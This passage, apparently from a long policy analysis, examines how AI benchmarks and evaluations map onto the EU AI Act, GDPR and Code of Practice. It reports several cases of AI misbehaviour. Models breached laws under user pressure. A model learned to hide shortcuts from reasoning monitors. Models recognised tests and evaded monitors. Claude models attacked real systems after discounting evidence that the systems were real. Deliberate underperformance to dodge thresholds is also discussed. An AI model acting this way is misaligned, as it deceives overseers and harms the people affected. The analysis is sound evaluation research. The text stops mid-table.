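### The case for a first attempt

COMPL-AI states that its results have no legal force, that it tests models in isolation from the products built on them, and that its scores cannot be used to judge compliance until someone sets standards for doing so. The tests are also broad rather than deep by design, with only a few benchmarks for each requirement.

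Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements", according to INSAIT. That description is fair as long as nobody treats the translation as finished. The COMPL-AI paper lists the provisions behind each requirement, so a lawyer can check every link and object to it, as the previous paragraphs do. Most benchmarks don't make this possible. The tests also showed which duties researchers had neglected. For instance, Qwen1.5-72B was among the better open models on general ability but had the lowest scores of all on fairness and calibration.

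The partners have since rebuilt the test suite. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*, the project's page for developers, warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. By March 2026 the list of tests no longer included those for copyright, personal data and watermarks, on which nearly every model had scored close to 1 or exactly 0. BBQ, the film recommendations and the calibration tests remained. Nine of the 27 tests measured general ability, such as mathematics and programming, although Guldimann and colleagues had criticised developers for concentrating on it.

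LatticeFlow AI also used COMPL-AI to test two small models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, built on models from Meta and Alibaba. The DeepSeek models ranked last on the leaderboard for cybersecurity, according to eeNews Europe's *LatticeFlow AI finds EU AI Act compliance gaps in DeepSeek models*. LatticeFlow AI reports that they were also more biased than the models they were built on, but less toxic. Comparing a model with the one it was built on, using the same tests, is probably the best use of such scores, because the comparison does not depend on where the law sets the limit.

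### LARA: ten ways to break the law at work

Aithos, a research non-profit in Amsterdam, released LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents) on 27 May 2026. LARA belongs to a newer group of evaluations that test legal alignment, meaning whether an AI system's conduct stays within the law. Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* describes ten scenarios, each built around one provision. Four of the provisions come from the GDPR, including transparency and data minimisation, and six come from the AI Act, including the bans on social scoring and on exploiting vulnerable people.

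Each run has three stages:

1. **Set-up.** The tested model receives a job, instructions and simulated tools such as email, a calendar and customer records. It cannot do what the instructions or the user want without breaching the provision.
2. **Conversation.** A second model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the tools' responses. It can read the tested model's internal reasoning, and it applies pressure if the model resists.
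3. **Verdict.** Three further models read the conversation together with the text of the law, and each decides whether the tested model complied.

In one scenario, an elderly woman contacts customer service because routine low-battery messages have worried her. The agent has instructions to offer every customer an upgrade, and all 12 models tried to sell her one. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested that her daughter might like to pay the extra €13. In another scenario, a manager asks for an overview of how engaged her team is, based on their messages. In a third, an executive tells the assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. This third scenario is much closer to the duty in Article 50 than 74 questions about being human.

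LARA also treats the law differently from COMPL-AI. A benchmark with fixed questions and answers works like one of Kaplow's rules, whereas LARA's judges, which are three language models, apply the provision to a particular conversation, as a court applies a legal standard. This loses less context because the judges can consider who asked for what and why, but the result depends on how well they interpret the law.

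Aithos had experts, including lawyers, review the AI judges' verdicts and correct them where necessary. They agreed with the judges 96.7 per cent of the time, but they were checking existing verdicts, which makes agreement more likely than if they had decided each case from scratch. *AI Models Flout EU Law in Up to 93% of Tested Scenarios* (Willing, 2026) reports that the review took more than 50 hours. Spread over more than 3,000 runs, that is about a minute per conversation.

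### The 93 per cent headline

Average compliance ranged from 54 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 7 per cent for Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.5 complied in about 38 per cent of runs, and Mistral, the only European model, in 12 per cent. The "up to 93%" in the headlines is therefore the failure rate of the worst model. Despite the wording, it refers to runs, since no model can fail 93 per cent of ten scenarios. The announcement by Aithos (2026), however, names Gemini 3.1 Pro as the worst model, with a failure rate of 90 per cent. MolTrust (2026) reports that by 8 June the newer Claude Opus 4.8 led the table with 63 per cent compliance.

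Aithos warns that these rates do not predict how often agents break the law in real use. Nobody told the models to obey the law, and the auditor's job was to keep pressing them to break it. Newswav's *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* describes a case in which the user needed three attempts before Claude agreed to rank employees by how likely they were to leave. The models are also supposed to resist in every scenario, so a model that refused every request would score 100 per cent. *EU-Agent-Bench*, a related benchmark, avoids part of this problem by using harmless requests that an agent could carry out either legally or illegally.

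In Aithos's two most striking results, all 12 models failed every run of the scenario about employees' emotions and every run of the one about Margaretha. In both scenarios it is debatable whether anyone broke the law, which casts doubt on Aithos's argument that legal provisions set explicit boundaries and so make wrong behaviour easier to define than right behaviour.

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, and exclude the analysis of what somebody has written. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the text of the ban does not mention biometric data, so courts could still accept Aithos' reading. But on the Commission's reading, a manager who has an AI search her team's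 emails for signs of low morale is not breaching this ban, though she may be breaching the GDPR.

The ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Pressing a frightened old woman to spend €13 is shabby, and a company that did it to thousands of customers might well meet that condition. But lawyers could easily disagree about whether one such sale does, and a pass-or-fail result hides that disagreement.

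Leaving out both scenarios would still leave the models with poor results. If all ten scenarios count equally, Claude Opus 4.7 would rise from 54 to about 68 per cent, and Kimi only from 7 to about 9. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that every model breaks some of Europe's most serious prohibitions every time.

### What it means for a model to break the law

A language model cannot breach the AI Act or the GDPR, because both laws impose their duties on people and organisations. Aithos itself says that the organisation that provides or deploys the agent is liable, and the company that supplies the underlying model is not. The version of *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* on the forum LessWrong adds that model developers have no real legal need to comply. A "violation" in LARA therefore means conduct that would put a company in breach if it happened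 in a real deployment.

The scenarios differ in which company would be liable and for what. In one, a financial firm instructs its assistant never to disclose which partners receive customers' data. The firm has already decided to break the law, and a model that complies is like an employee who goes along with it. A refusal would be a useful obstacle, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 92 per cent of these runs, but the GDPR does not require software to disobey its owner. By contrast, the manager who asks about her team's emotions may know nothing about the law. Her single question, which no one in charge approved, could make her employer liable, so a model that refuses protects the company as well as the staff.

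Even then, having the model refuse is only one way to comply. The employer could also block such requests with a filter, keep the agent away from staff emails, or train its managers. LARA tests an agent without these safeguards, so a low score shows that a company needs them, but not whether it already has them. Low scores are still worth publishing because many businesses presumably assume that a well-known model will refuse to do anything illegal, and LARA gives them good reason to doubt it.

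### Checking the company, and checking what a model knows

If the law binds companies, much of the evidence about compliance should come from them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements and lists ways to verify each one. It distinguishes tests, which measure how a system behaves, from controls, which establish that a procedure, document or safeguard exists. Of the 66 methods in its tables, 53 are controls and 13 are tests.

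| Duty | COMPL-AI | Buscemi and colleagues | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | No requirement | Seven controls, such as a manual override | One scenario |
| Interpreting output | Calibration | Plain language (a control); calibration belongs under accuracy | None |
| Explaining output | No test available | Two tests, such as whether the system gives reasons for single decisions | None |
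| Telling people about AI | 74 questions | Whether users see a notice (a control) | An assistant that has to hide what it is |
| Non-discrimination | Five benchmarks | Two tests and three controls | Social scoring only |

The two mappings differ on what calibration measures and on whether anyone can test explanations. This is partly because COMPL-AI covers only language models, whereas Buscemi and colleagues want a method for any AI system. Their example is software that detects cyberattacks on Scania's vehicles, and engineers have better tools for explaining what such a system has flagged.

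A list made up mostly of controls distorts the law less than COMPL-AI does, because checking for a notice is very close to what Article 50 requires. But it also leaves more undecided. For discrimination, the assessor is to verify that the developer has applied fairness metrics to protected groups, but the list does not specify which metric to use or how large a gap is acceptable. The draft European standard on bias leaves the same decisions to providers.

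A fourth approach is to test what models know about the law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that covers only the right to water. In one scenario, the fictional state of Hydronia spends its money on industrial projects while the taps in a poor settlement run dry. The model has to identify the kind of failure, choose the rule that applies, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies.

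Gemini 3 did best with 58 per cent overall, ahead of GPT-5 with 54, Claude Opus 4.7 with 51 and a small open model, Qwen 3.5-9B, with 34. The three leading models chose the right rule more than 70 per cent of the time, but none ranked the rules correctly in more than a quarter of cases. These figures are tentative. Three scenarios received no expert ratings because reviewers dropped out. The team marked the remedies with an automatic scorer tuned to the opinions of two people who had rated 40 answers. Those two people agreed on whether an answer was good enough only slightly more often than chance would predict.

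Thais and colleagues suggest that such results could support the fundamental rights impact assessments that the AI Act requires of some deployers. COMPL-AI offers a summary of its benchmark scores for the same purpose. A welfare office could use either to learn something about the model it is buying, but would learn little about the people its own system will affect.

A model may also know the law and still not follow it. In one of LARA's published conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 warned a manager about profiling her employees' state of mind, then cited her authority and wrote the profile anyway.

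## Systemic risk: from the AI Act's definition to four risks and their tests

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of the most advanced ones, who must evaluate their models for "systemic risk", reduce that risk, and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the model itself, before anyone builds a recruitment tool or a customer service agent on it, so model tests matter more here than anywhere else in the Act.

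The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers a broad range of harms but limits their cause. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products companies build on it.

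Few serious harms fall outside that list. A model that helps a terrorist make nerve gas could meet the definition, and so perhaps could one that marks down women's CVs in hiring software used by a thousand employers. But nobody can test a model for harm to society as a whole. The legislature therefore set a numerical threshold to decide which models to regulate, and a group of experts later chose four risks that their providers must always assess.

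### A threshold in training compute

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever somebody releases a more advanced one. The definition includes no test. As a proxy, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers).

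Engineers estimate this figure with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it takes 1.08 × 10^25, and the presumption applies.

Compute's main advantage is that a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asked companies to make this estimate whenever they had good reason to expect a model to exceed the threshold. Compute is a weaker guide to what the model can do. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) points out that capability also depends heavily on the quality of the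 training data. The smaller model in the example could be the more capable one if its developer chose its training text more carefully.

The Act allows for this, because benchmarks and other technical tools can also show that a model has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. But somebody has to notice such a model first, whereas the compute threshold applies automatically.

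### How discrimination left the list

The Act does not list the systemic risks a provider must assess, although one of its recitals gives examples, including harmful bias and discrimination. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Companies can use it to show that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard exists, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission's AI Office selected independent experts to write the Code, and hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society commented on the drafts.

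| Version | Risks on the main list | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Several, including discrimination | On the list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; manipulation; discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | The same without discrimination | Optional |
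| Final Code, July 2025 | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | Providers must consider it and decide whether it is systemic |

After the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, wanted a broader entry on discrimination, without the qualifier "large-scale". The second draft kept the qualifier and gave as examples the widespread use of models in high-stakes decisions and models that pass illegal patterns on to many products.

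The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) says that, when choosing the risks, the experts considered how quickly a harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it. They also considered whether model providers could assess the risk, and whether existing work had shown that such an assessment was possible. Whether a test existed therefore influenced which harms went on the list. This does not explain why discrimination was dropped from it, since researchers had far more tests for bias than for loss of control.

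CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' explanation that such risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They meant laws such as the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission from 5Rights Foundation, Article 19 and others, replies to three more arguments for the change: that companies could comply more easily if the Code followed their existing safety frameworks, that harm to rights arises more in the finished system than in the model, and that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

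The last argument is that discrimination doesn't fit the definition because it isn't specific to the most advanced models. Small, old models discriminate too, whereas a weak model is little help to someone planning a large cyberattack. CDT responds with research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones did, but could also be more prejudiced against it. This shows that the harm can grow with scale, which is not quite the same as being specific to the most advanced models.

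The drafters' reading of "specific" is therefore natural, but it means that the words "fundamental rights" in the same sentence cover very little, because few violations of rights require a frontier model. Some politicians who had negotiated the Act objected to it in March 2025. According to the civil society letter, they held that a risk could be systemic because of its reach or its foreseeable effects, and that the drafters should not narrow the term further.

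The argument about other laws is weaker. CDT points out that many products built on a powerful model are not high-risk systems, so most of the Act's protections for rights do not cover them. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A small company that rents access to a model also cannot do much about bias in the model's parameters. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares powerful models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying each type of car that uses one.

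A model's bias becomes illegal discrimination only when somebody uses the model to make decisions, just as a model that can write malware needs a criminal to use it. Cyber offence stayed on the list, so the need for a user does not explain why discrimination was left off.

The argument about existing frameworks is probably the most revealing. According to the letter, only one of the company frameworks that the drafters cited seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The companies had built their frameworks around catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and the mandatory list came to resemble what they were already testing. This was practical because the companies employed people who knew how to run those tests, but it also meant that the regulated companies' priorities helped determine what a legal term covered.

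Hugging Face's response, *EU AI Act*, objects to the selected risks, as rights groups did. The company, which hosts AI models for others to download, hopes that regular updates will let companies concentrate on more immediate risks.

### What providers must still consider

The final version partly answered these objections. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues name four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess:

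- **CBRN:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example against power grids.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

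Signatories must also list other risks that their model might pose. The Code gives examples, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, mental health and the environment, and risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. Signatories then decide which of these risks are systemic. The essential characteristics of a systemic risk come from the AI Act's definition: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

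Every signatory therefore has to consider whether discrimination is a systemic risk, but each company decides this for itself. It can use the same reasoning that took discrimination off the mandatory list, conclude that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and stop there. If it decides that the risk is systemic, it has to work out scenarios, evaluate the model and reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as it would for cyber offence.

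Even for the four specified risks, the Code sets no pass mark. Each company defines its own tiers of risk, justifies them to the AI Office, and decides which level is acceptable. The Code's rules on how to test are more exact. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

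Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. A company can avoid this if its model scores no higher than an existing "safe reference model" on simple benchmarks and nothing else points to a greater risk. This gives the company a reason not to try very hard to get a high score.

### What 194,955 questions cover

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well popular benchmarks cover the Code. They reviewed the documents of five large developers and collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five in common use and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. About 59 per cent of the questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 30 per cent from BBQ, the benchmark of social stereotypes.

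The Code lists capabilities and tendencies that can lead to systemic risk, such as planning far ahead or making things up. The team worked with 22 of them. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tagged every question with the ones it tests. To check the judge, experts labelled 597 of the questions. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

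The judge found five questions about autonomy and none about evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research.

The kappa from the expert check shows that the judge recognises common categories, but it is weak evidence about rare ones such as these. The whole collection contained only 31 questions about offensive hacking, so the 597 questions checked had roughly a one in ten chance of including even one. The zeros are still believable, because exam and trivia questions are unlikely to test whether a model hides its actions from its operators.

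The team's figures for the four specified risks need more care. The Code does not link risks to particular capabilities, so Prandi and colleagues made the links themselves and added up the tags:

| Risk | Tags counted | "Coverage" | Tags for the central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN capabilities) |
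| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber capabilities) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading human oversight) |

From the 88.2 per cent, Prandi and colleagues conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. The figure does not show that it is well equipped to measure manipulation, because about 94 per cent of the manipulation tags are for hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact, or for discriminatory bias. Most of the hallucination tags come from MMLU, since a model that gets an exam question wrong has stated something false. Such errors are not manipulation, and a model that answers every question correctly could still be good at manipulating people.

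The percentage also comes from dividing tags by questions, which does not give the share of questions that cover a risk. The judge assigned more than 212,000 tags to 194,955 questions, so some questions have several. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent, concern manipulation directly. Since all six benchmarks consist of questions and answers, none of the 642 can show whether a model changed a real person's mind.

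The same substitution inflates the counts in the other rows. Of the 844 tags for loss of control, 813 are for misalignment with human intent. Most of those 813 are on MMLU questions about ethical theory, which a model can answer correctly while still disobeying its operator.

### Tests that the benchmarks leave out

The six benchmarks do not include the specialised evaluations that developers use to look for dangerous capabilities. SecureBio, a biology test, appears in the documents of two of the five developers, but Prandi and colleagues did not analyse it. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations from outside organisations. Their study therefore shows that popular public benchmarks miss most of what the Code covers, but other evaluations may test for it.

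By late 2026, developers and government institutes were running much more realistic tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes a cyber-offence test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, breaking into a realistic network is far closer to the legal harm than answering an exam question about hacking.

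The best evidence on biological weapons risk comes from testing people in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI help. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Such trials take months, and the models in this one were out of date by the time it was published, so developers also rely on quicker assessments. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

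Researchers also test some of the abilities for which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model opportunities to sabotage safety monitoring, and the model did not take them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent. Researchers mostly test manipulation through experiments in which a model tries to change what people believe or do.

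These tests capture more of the legal harm than a benchmark does, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Few outsiders can rebuild the institute's network or obtain a model without its safeguards, whereas anyone can download MMLU and repeat a company's result. Prandi and colleagues are right that confidential evaluations do little for public accountability, however good they are.

### Two triggers instead of one

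Benchmarks could also help decide which models fall under the systemic risk duties. Two studies by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) propose ways to do this, but neither represents the Commission's position.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want to measure capability directly instead of inferring it from compute. In their example, a model takes four established benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and the results form one score:

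capability score = Σ (weight × benchmark result)

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results along which models differ most. A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as well as a reference model. The study uses GPT-4o as an example. A model that does badly on individual benchmarks need not be tested on the rest.

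GPT-4o dates from 2024 and would be a very low bar today, so the study recommends updating the reference model every six months. It leaves the enforcement authority to choose the model on legal, policy and risk grounds. This is sensible because choosing the model means deciding how many companies to regulate, while working out the weights is a task for statisticians.

A developer could also easily lower the score on purpose. Suppose the reference model scores 70, a new model scores 71, and the programming benchmark has a weight of 0.2. The developer can get the new model below the threshold by losing just over five points on programming. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose measures against deliberate underperformance.

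Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, adds safety benchmark results as a second trigger. High capability does not always mean high risk, and a model some way behind the leaders may still give dangerous answers about weapons. Safety benchmarks test for such answers directly. AILuminate uses public and secret prompts to try to elicit harmful responses in 12 categories, and many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time. Vanschoren would consider evidence of both capability and safety when classifying a model.

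The proposal splits testing into two stages to save money. All models would take the capability tests and some inexpensive tests for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded the capability threshold, or were meant for sensitive fields such as medicine, would go on to full safety tests, including those for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

Leaving the CBRN test out of the first stage saves effort but undermines the reason for the second trigger. A mediocre model that was good at explaining nerve agents would fall below the capability threshold, pass the tests for manipulation and loss of control, and never be tested for CBRN risk. A short CBRN test in the first stage would close this gap with modest extra effort. Vanschoren also concedes that tests for manipulation and loss of control are still early in development, yet the first stage depends on them.

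### When the model adapts to the test

Better tests do not solve the problem of drift, because training can teach a model to satisfy the test but not its purpose. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives an example. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to take a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

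After the penalty was introduced, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A safety team that counted only the openly discussed ones would have reported a great improvement. The penalty had partly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts, so its written reasoning became a worse guide to what it was doing. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

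A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The third draft of the Code counted it as deception if a model detects an evaluation and deliberately does worse. The final Code lists the ability to recognise evaluations as a possible source of systemic risk. It also requires evaluators to minimise the chance that a model deceives them, for example by training it further or changing its prompts or tools.

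Recognition can reverse a comparison between two models. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, then:

measured rate of misconduct = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose that two models behave well whenever they recognise a test. The old model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real cases and recognises half of its tests, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5 per cent. The new model misbehaves more often, in 15 per cent of real cases, but it recognises 80 per cent of its tests, so its measured rate is 3 per cent and it looks safer.

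Recent evaluations have run into this problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often stated that they were in a test. The attack rate alone cannot show whether the newer models behave better, detect tests better, or both.

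The opposite mistake, treating a real system as a simulated one, can cause harm directly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted the evidence that the systems were real and carried on.

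## Harmful manipulation: a legal ban and the experiments that stand in for it

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the Code's four specified risks that the AI Act also bans outright. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025, and authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking it. To establish a breach, they have to consider how an AI system influenced somebody, what that person would otherwise have done, and how much harm followed or was likely to follow. Researchers can measure parts of this before a model is released. They can test whether the model changes people's opinions, count the manipulative tactics in its replies, or measure whether it sways small decisions in a staged setting.

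### The five elements of the ban

The Commission originally proposed to ban only "subliminal" techniques. Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The final text has five elements, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, interpret them roughly as follows:

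1. **A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.** Examples are an image that flashes by too quickly to notice, a message tailored to someone's weaknesses, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, because a system can pick up such techniques in training.
2. **Material distortion of behaviour.** The technique must aim to change behaviour substantially, or have that effect.
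3. **An appreciably impaired ability to decide.** To make an informed decision, people need to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may be affecting them. The technique must substantially reduce their ability to decide in this way.
4. **A decision the person would not otherwise have taken.** Authorities don't have to prove that a decision changed, only that the technique was likely to change it. They normally consider an average member of the affected group, but can look at one individual if the manipulation was personal.
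5. **Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely.** The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its severity matters, as do the number and vulnerability of the people affected, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

The "average" person comes from consumer law and is not a statistical concept. An authority judges how a reasonably well-informed person would typically react, and does not have to show that a practice misled any particular percentage of people. The percentages from an experiment can inform that judgement but not replace it.

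Persuasion remains legal. According to the European Commission, it involves being open about one's aims, providing relevant and accurate information, and leaving people free to weigh it. However, the Court of Justice has held that even true information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

The Code of Practice covers manipulation of large populations and important decision-makers, and Samwald and colleagues include persuasion among the means. The ban can protect a single lonely user, whose manipulation would hardly count as a systemic risk. A model that could swing an election using only true statements might be a systemic risk under the Code without breaking the ban.

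### Persuasion experiments

Persuasion experiments fit the Code better than they fit the ban, because they measure how much a model changes people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

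One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. These are large effects for conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

The most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which the Commission gives as an example of manipulation, added less than half a point. So the method that raised the score most looks like lawful persuasion, if the facts are right.

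However, 19 per cent of the models' claims across all the experiments were inaccurate, and telling the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. The errors do not seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, its persuasive effect was 0.7 points smaller than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was not a clean comparison of honesty with lying. But it shows that a model told to deceive can score about the same for persuasion as one that wasn't.

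A person can also change their opinion without making a different decision. Someone who moves from 30 to 42 on the scale still disagrees with the statement and may never act on it.

### Counting dark patterns

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for techniques instead of effects. "Dark patterns" are design tricks that steer people against their own intentions, such as a website that hides the button for cancelling a subscription. DarkBench uses 660 prompts to try to bring out six such patterns in chatbots. Three language models judge whether each reply contains the pattern.

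The 14 models in the study, all now several generations old, showed the patterns in 48 per cent of replies on average. The most common, at 79 per cent, was "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it. "User retention" came next at 77 per cent, and sycophancy was the rarest at 13 per cent. The prompts were designed to provoke these patterns, so the figures do not measure how often the patterns occur in ordinary use.

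Some of the patterns also match the legal concept only loosely. For example, a model shows "harmful generation" if it writes an essay praising starvation diets at a user's request. That may be dangerous, but it doesn't manipulate the user.

User retention is closer, since it covers attempts to build a sense of friendship that could keep people using the product. In one prompt, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks the model to be a friend for a while. Llama 3 70B showed the pattern in 97 per cent of its replies in this category. The judging models agreed reasonably well with human annotators about which replies showed it (kappa 0.62 to 0.72). But a kind reply to a lonely person can count as a dark pattern even if it doesn't impair anyone's judgement.

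### Google DeepMind's staged decisions

The evaluation closest to the ban measures both techniques and effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one option. In half of these conversations, it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear or false urgency. In the other half, it had the same kind of goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone.

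Participants could then act on their opinion by donating part of a small bonus to a campaign group, staking about £1 on their investment strategy, or giving up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

The table compares the model with the cards. An odds ratio of 1 means both had the same effect, and a higher ratio means the model's effect was larger.

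| Outcome and instructions | Policy | Investment | Supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, told to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Switched sides, told not to deceive | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Committed money, told to manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Committed money, told not to deceive | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

Another model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found them in 30.3 per cent of replies when the instructions called for them and in 8.8 per cent when they did not. But the instructions made no significant difference to how many people switched sides, signed a petition or donated. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with fewer changes of mind, and attacks on other groups with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since the persuading model may have used guilt when it was already failing to convince someone.

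The model hid its goal in both cases, whereas the European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, so the study does not quite compare manipulation with honest persuasion. The cards were also one-sided, so an odds ratio near 1 means that the model had about as much influence as biased reading material, not that it had none.

### Which elements the tests reach

| Element of the ban | Persuasion experiments | DarkBench | Google DeepMind's evaluation |
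|---|---|---|---|
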